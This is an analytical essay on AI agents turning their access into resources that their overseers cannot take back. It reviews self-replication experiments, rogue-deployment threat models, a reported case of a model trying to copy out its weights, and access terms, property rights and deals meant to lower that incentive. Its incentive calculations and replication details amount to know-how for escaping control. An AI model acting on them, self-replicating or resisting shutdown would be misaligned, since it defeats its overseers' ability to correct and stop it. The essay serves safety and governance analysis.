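In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to break into a server on an isolated test network, copy a model and its supporting software there, and run it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they copied a Qwen model.

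| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
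| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

The closed models in the table have since had several successors, so the best current rate is probably higher. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single instruction on one rented machine and copied itself to a second. That copy made another on a third machine, and that one made a copy on a fourth. The machines were on three continents, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

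The test conditions made this easier than it would be elsewhere. Air and colleagues gave the agents the target's address. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the defences that companies normally use, and it stored a password where the agent could find it once inside. The researchers also gave each target suitable accelerators and enough disk space. They think the main bottleneck would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with such hardware on the open internet, and they did not test this.

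Copies multiply only if each one makes, on average, more than one other before someone shuts it down, so an assessor can't predict their eventual number from a success rate alone. With a 33 percent success rate and one attempt per target, each copy needs more than three suitable targets. In one controlled chain of copies, the success rate was 9 percent at the second step and 6 percent at the third, where a copy would need about 16 targets. Time would limit copying less, since a successful copy takes 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Whether copies multiply therefore depends mostly on how many suitable machines there are, which nobody has measured.

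Two earlier tests did not measure whether a model could carry out the whole process of copying itself to a machine it had to break into. Air and colleagues describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a Qwen model copied itself in 70 percent of attempts, but the model already had direct access to the second machine. RepliBench tests the required skills separately. In 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

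It's also unclear in what sense Claude or GPT would survive. A Qwen model that Opus 4.6 has installed is a different model with its own habits, and it would serve Opus 4.6's goals only as far as its instructions led it to. It is a proxy in the sense used earlier, so Opus 4.6 should value the Qwen model's work less than its own.

The machines' owners can delete the copies, so this computing power is revocable too, but it costs the agent nothing. Other agents may have to pay for machines. Air and colleagues estimate that renting one that can run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. At those rates, a million dollars would run 57 to 114 such copies for a year.

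All these experiments measured whether models can replicate when told to. The evidence conflicts on whether they would try without being told to. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, while its measure of models' ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. But another group found that more than half of the models it tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running.

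### High and low estimates

In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of AI agents that acquire their own resources and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to such agents operating at large scale, though its authors disagreed about whether agents would reach that scale. The analysis is now two years old and was about agents that did not yet exist.

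For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or made one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

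These two findings can be reconciled. A minimal deployment can be a very small share of an agent's former working power. For example, an agent could run for a long time on one accelerator out of 1,000, or 0.1 percent. The two findings also concern different settings. The 2024 analysis covered agents on outside machines, where no single party can switch everything off, while the 2026 report covered agents on the company's own computers, where one party can. Finally, "no decisive barrier" means only that nothing makes reaching a large scale impossible, and it may still be unlikely.

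The largest difference is probably income. A fixed sum runs out, but an agent that earns more than it spends can grow. Suppose the agent with $1 million spends all its money on computing power each month, renting about 500 accelerators at first, and has only its earnings to spend the next month. After a year, it shrinks to 14 percent of its original scale if each dollar spent on computing power earns 90 cents, and grows to 157 percent if each dollar earns $1.10.

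| Assumptions | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no usable model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Money spread over a year, but a bank freezes it in the third week | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Money spread over a year, constant prices | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| The same, with capability becoming 13 times cheaper each year | 4% | 5% | 54% |
| All money spent monthly, each dollar earning 90 cents | 50% | 45% | 14% |
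| All money spent monthly, each dollar earning $1.10 | 50% | 55% | 157% |

The rows with earnings assume constant prices, and every row except the first assumes that the agent's new model does the same work as well as the old one did.

The estimate for the first day depends almost entirely on whether the agent has a model to run and how fast it spends. The estimate for a month depends mainly on whether anyone finds and freezes the money. Over a year, earnings and falling prices matter most, and small differences compound. If the agent earns $1.10 for each dollar it spends, it stops growing when seizures and closures take more than about 9 percent of its money each month.

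An agent may not be able to earn even $1.10 for each dollar it spends. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that agents should be able to compete for work because they can charge much less than a person, and reports that some experiments with self-funding agents have succeeded while many have failed. But the agent would also compete with other AI systems. Anyone can download the same open-weight model and rent the same accelerators, so the price of work that the model can do should fall towards the cost of running it. A legitimate business also wouldn't have to cover losses from seizures. Honest work would then earn the agent little more than it spends. Crime might pay better, but it would also give banks and police more reason to look for the agent.

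Operating at large scale also makes it harder for an agent to survive for long. An agent renting 1,000 accelerators is a notable customer that many people deal with, while an agent renting one looks like any other small account. A useful comparison is Emotet, a malicious program mentioned in *Personality Self-Replicators*. Police from eight countries seized its servers in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. Completely removing something small and widely copied may be much harder than stopping it from becoming large.

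For the agents that METR studied, the estimates of a few percent or less have better support than the higher ones. METR found that these agents could finish engineering projects that take experts days or weeks when the work was easy to check, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent will do. Renting accelerators and running a model on them is mostly engineering, but keeping money and machines for a year while people are looking for them takes the skills at which these agents were weaker. METR also knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

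That evidence describes agents from February and March 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Anyone applying these estimates to a newer agent should first test the abilities that limited the older ones. Better engineering skills would do little to raise the one-year figure if the agent still couldn't hide its money. A large improvement in stealth, however, could move the agent from the second row of the table towards the last.

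## Setting terms of access so that conversion pays less

The company that runs the coding agent sets the terms of the agent's access, which affect every quantity that determines whether conversion is worthwhile for the agent: how likely withdrawal seems to the agent (h), how well access converts into something lasting (k), how useful the result is once access has ended (q), and how likely someone is to notice (p). Most changes to these terms mean the company loses some useful work, and a few that look protective make conversion more attractive.

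### The threat of withdrawal

A company wants to be able to end an agent's access at any time to limit the damage if the agent misbehaves. But a credible threat of withdrawal also gives the agent a reason to convert its access before losing it. If the agent is patient and the substitute is permanent, lowering the withdrawal rate from 10 percent a month to 1 percent raises the break-even yield from about 9 percent to 50 percent.

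Sekatskaya (2026) similarly argues in *Against Coercion* that an AI that must adopt its designers' values or be destroyed has reason to conceal its own. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy out its weights 35 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent in baseline scenarios that didn't mention the new training objective. The threat was retraining rather than loss of access, and the model is now old, so the result is only indirect evidence about how current agents would react to losing an account.

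The company can keep its power to withdraw access and still offer secure access, because the agent's incentive depends on when it expects the company to use that power. The threat of withdrawal discourages conversion if withdrawal mostly follows conversion, but encourages it if withdrawal is likely whatever the agent does. Salib and Goldstein (2026) observe in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that further penalties do little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to turn it off. In the earlier example of an agent exchanging a tenth of its access for a server, the chance of discovery had to exceed 62 percent to deter the agent when the withdrawal rate was 10 percent, but only 2.2 percent when the rate was 1 percent.

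False accusations weaken this deterrent. If the company has a 1 percent chance each month of ending an agent's access over a false accusation, on top of a 1 percent chance of ending it for other reasons, the break-even yield falls from 0.50 to 0.34. A review before any permanent closure would therefore protect the company as well as the agent.

The company can also suspend access instead of ending it. Let A be the value of access while it is working and S its value during a suspension. If u is the monthly chance that a suspended account comes back, then:

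A = r + g[(1 − h)A + hS]

S = g[uA + (1 − u)S]

Suppose the company has a 10 percent chance each month of suspending the account, and suspensions last two months on average, so u is 0.5. With a g of 0.99, the access is worth about 84 months of use, compared with 9 if every closure were permanent. The break-even yield rises from 0.09 to 0.84. The company can stop the agent just as often while giving it far less reason to convert, provided the agent believes its access will return. If one suspension in ten were permanent, the break-even yield would drop to 0.46.

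Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, draw the same distinction in law between an off-switch, which suspends a system while preserving its weights and state, and a kill-switch, which destroys it. They argue that US law could require an off-switch even for future AIs that had the fundamental rights of natural persons, much as it allows quarantine and pre-trial detention for people. They don't propose such rights for current systems.

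### Daily and monthly leases

A lease grants access for a fixed term and ends unless the company renews it. Short leases seem safer because the company can end access sooner, but they can also make the agent's position much less secure.

A 1 percent chance of non-renewal is mild when renewal is monthly, but when it is daily, the chance of losing access within 30 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. With daily renewal, the break-even yield is about 0.04, so a patient agent would exchange its account for almost any permanent resource.

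If the company keeps the monthly chance of non-renewal at 1 percent, the chance at each daily renewal has to be about 1 in 3,000. The agent can then expect to keep its access for as long as under a monthly lease, so the shorter term gives it no extra reason to convert. The shorter term also gives the agent less time to misuse its access after the company decides not to renew. If the company can't end a lease early and makes that decision at a random moment, the agent has 15 days left on average under a monthly lease and half a day under a daily one.

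If the company also divides the $2,000 monthly budget into daily amounts, the agent can divert at most about $67 at once. If secure access is worth about 50 months of budget, an agent that could take a whole month's budget for nothing would gain only if the chance of discovery was below about 2 percent. For a day's budget, the chance would have to be below about 0.07 percent. Daily amounts protect the company if each transfer carries its own risk of discovery, but not if the company would notice only the total, because thirty small transfers are then no riskier than one large one.

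More frequent renewals also give the system more chances to fail by accident. Suppose one renewal in a thousand fails and a failure ends access for good. With a 1 percent monthly chance of deliberate non-renewal, the break-even yield is 0.48 under monthly leases but 0.20 under daily ones. If someone restores access the next morning, the agent loses only a day's work, so a company that uses daily leases should promise to restore any that lapse by mistake.

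### What restrictions cost in useful work

An agent with a non-transferable budget can spend it only on approved services, such as the company's own cloud account. Because the agent can't move the money to an outside account, it can turn much less of it into resources that the company can't withdraw. It may still use computing power to produce something that outlasts its access.

Suppose that making the budget non-transferable reduces the agent's best yield from 0.9 to 0.3, and that what the agent obtains loses usefulness at the same rate as money in an outside account. The earlier calculation put the break-even yield for such money at 0.97 when the withdrawal rate is 1 percent a month and 0.19 when it is 10 percent. The restriction doesn't change the agent's decision at either rate, because a yield of 0.9 was already too low at 1 percent and a yield of 0.3 is still high enough at 10 percent.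 It makes a profitable conversion unprofitable only when the withdrawal rate is between about 1.2 and 5.8 percent a month.

Blocking the agent from making outside purchases can still be worthwhile, since the company may misjudge the rate the agent expects. How much work the company loses depends on the job. If a tenth of the agent's useful work requires outside purchases, the company could lose up to a tenth of the agent's output, or it could have employees make those purchases.

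Restrictions can also backfire, because making the access less useful raises the conversion yield of every substitute. Suppose the company's new limits on the agent's permissions slow its testing by a fifth but still let it buy a server. A server that was 60 percent as useful as the cloud account is now 75 percent as useful. With a withdrawal rate of 0.5 percent a month, the break-even yield is 0.67, so the restriction has made the server worth buying.

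The best permissions to remove are those that help with conversion but not with the job. In Zhu and Wang's example, a read-only computing instance came with an administrator's credential that the task never needed, so the credential could be removed without affecting the task.

| Term of access | Effect on the incentive | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Non-transferable budget | Lowers k for money | Outside purchases need an employee |
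| Limit on each purchase | Reduces how much the agent can convert at once | Delays; four approvals a month at half a day each take about 7 percent of the agent's time |
| Narrow permissions | Lower k if they block conversion; raise it if they only slow the job | None for permissions the job never uses, possibly a lot for others |
| Purchases that end with the company's account | Lowers q | Useful services also stop if the account closes by mistake |
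| Unspent budget carries over | Removes the loss from leaving money unspent | None directly, but more money is available to misuse |
| Published grounds for withdrawal | Lowers h if the agent believes them | None directly, but the company gives up some discretion |

If purchases ended whenever the account closed, the agent would have no reason to buy five years of hosting as insurance against the company closing it. But the company's customers would also lose the billing site if an expired payment card closed the account. It makes sense for employees, rather than the agent, to choose which services survive a closure.

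In the earlier example, letting the agent carry over unspent money removes most of its reason to move the $300 left at the end of the month. But after a year of such months the balance would be $3,600, nearly two months' budget, so the company would probably want to cap it.

### Letting AIs own property

These terms are all meant to make conversion less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that the law let AIs acquire secure resources openly. Their proposal concerns artificial general intelligences (systems at least as capable and independent as people) whose goals conflict with ours. They would give these AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage.

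The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off at peace. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably solve this. It makes AIs better off only by making people worse off, so the AIs would doubt that people would honour it for long. Trade, by contrast, benefits both sides. In their model, each completed contract is worth 3 to each party, so after 1,667 contracts each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Property rights matter because without them an AI's owner could take what it earned.

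The model does not include discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general just mean that more trades are needed. But discounting also limits the total value of any number of trades. If each trade counts for w times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. With a discount factor g of 0.99 a month, monthly trades are worth 300 in total and daily trades about 9,000, so only daily trade makes peace the better choice. If there is also a 1 percent chance each month that people cancel the AIs' rights, the daily trades are worth only about 4,500, and attacking is better again.

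The payoffs are schematic, so the exact threshold means little. But the calculation shows that the withdrawal rate matters to this proposal too, because an AI has less reason to cooperate if people seem likely to cancel its rights.

*The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) argues that AIs that owned property would have a reason to keep the peace with humans even if they didn't want human labour. The other American states could easily defeat Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion of wealth, but doing so would make everyone's property less secure. Similarly, an AI that owned property would fear that if AIs expropriated humans, it might be next. Assadi adds that AIs with a right to wages could choose whether to repay their training costs, so companies would have a commercial reason to build AIs that wanted to repay them.

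Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, because that AI would have no other AIs to fear. The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate so well that they don't need property rights among themselves. In January 2026, Assadi estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself on a fixed supply of chips. If the chance is higher, property rights are less reliable as protection.

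### Secure property as an irrevocable resource

One objection to giving AIs property rights is that legal property is itself irrevocable. An AI that owned money in its own name would lose less of it to seizure, so property rights raise q and lower d. They would prevent most of the seizures and closures that could stop the self-funding agent described earlier from growing.

Salib and Goldstein take this objection seriously. They conclude that rights would increase the danger if three conditions held together:

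- The AI is already powerful enough to threaten people, but not so powerful that conflict would cost it nothing.
- It can use its rights to become meaningfully more powerful.
- It gains so much power that conflict no longer has a serious cost and trade with people no longer has a benefit.

Rights would then have delayed a conflict that people might have won until they had no chance of winning it.

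Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence, and could require them to disclose how they use computing power. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or the right to make certain contracts. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how far the violation moved the AI towards becoming ungovernable, since the violation might not have caused any harm yet. Penalties can also be proportionate, so that an AI that commits a small violation still has a reason not to commit a larger one.

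They also argue that people don't need a perfect off-switch. One that worked only some of the time would still reduce what the AI could expect to gain from conflict, and so would a system that could cripple production of advanced chips in an emergency.

The claim that rights reduce risk on balance depends heavily on what would happen without them. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI powerful enough to threaten people but without rights is practically certain to attack, so rights can only reduce the chance of conflict. If the AI would have accepted shutdown without rights, giving it property adds to its resources without preventing an attack. Salib and Goldstein think early rights for weaker systems would do little harm, because people could still control those systems. But they also expect it to be hard to tell when systems are about to become dangerous, which is when extra resources would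 matter most.

Another worry is that people might be unable to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AIs did something frightening enough, people would probably unite against them, and the rights wouldn't prevent a response. This reassures people but makes the rights less secure for AIs, who would have to include the chance of an emergency, real or mistaken, in their withdrawal rate. Credible withdrawal therefore still gives AIs a reason to convert access early, although the decision to withdraw now belongs to a whole society rather than one company.

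An A-corp, the AI-controlled company described earlier, would be a partial compromise. Alexander and Simon point out that governments can dissolve the corporations they create. The company's property could be secure against the AI's former operator but not against the state.

American legislators have mostly moved in the opposite direction. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs by June. Ohio's H.B. 469 would explicitly prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, led by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on AI personhood and says that nobody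 should design AI systems that deserve it. These rules would make it harder for an agent to hold property legally, but they would also rule out offering it legal ownership as an alternative to secretly converting its access.

### Deals that don't require ownership

A company could pay an AI for cooperating without making it a legal owner. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* and several other essays discuss such deals. The most detailed proposal is Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Better models will soon replace such an AI, so it has few good alternatives to a deal.

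The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research, report security weaknesses and not misuse the access it receives. The trustees would hold most of the money in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then direct the spending, as long as the uses were harmless.

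The break-even model gives a rough estimate of the price of a deal, which is much lower when access is secure. With a withdrawal rate of 1 percent, the agent that converted a tenth of its access gained about one month of use, worth $2,000 at the coding agent's budget. Suppose the agent values a dollar in escrow as much as a dollar in its budget and thinks it has an even chance of being paid in five years. With a g of 0.99, the company would have to promise about $7,300. At a withdrawal rate of 10 percent, the same conversion gains about five months, and the price rises to around $37,000.

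Doubt about payment doubles the price in this example, and Redwood Research considers credible commitment the central problem. AIs can't enforce contracts in court, and people control much of what AIs know. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* says this leaves AIs vulnerable when judging a promise. Prompt payment would help. *A taxonomy of barriers* favours deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, so that the AI doesn't have to rely on a long-term promise.

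Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that developers could use a small payment to persuade a sufficiently risk-averse AI not to rebel. Suppose rebelling would give an AI an even chance of gaining everything or nothing, and its utility is the square root of its resources. It would accept a guaranteed quarter instead, while a risk-neutral AI would want half. But risk aversion also makes conversion more attractive if the AI's access is insecure. The same AI would exchange an account with an even chance of closing for a secure server only a quarter as useful.

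Any deal depends on the AI wanting something the developer can provide. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that this is hard to discuss without treating AI as if it were human. Current agents may also be too inconsistent to keep a deal. Redwood Research warns that a model might agree to a deal in one conversation and fail to act on it in others, or agree even though it had never been sabotaging anything.

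Escrow partly answers the objection to secure property because the agent doesn't control the money. If trustees spend it on keeping the billing software online, they serve the agent's goal while its surviving share stays at zero. But Redwood Research's suggested uses include buying computing power for the AI to think about its values and running copies of it in a data centre. Those uses would let the agent do more after withdrawal, so the company would need to settle what the trustees may buy before agreeing on a price. If it ruled those uses out, an agent that mainly wanted to keep running would have less reason to accept.
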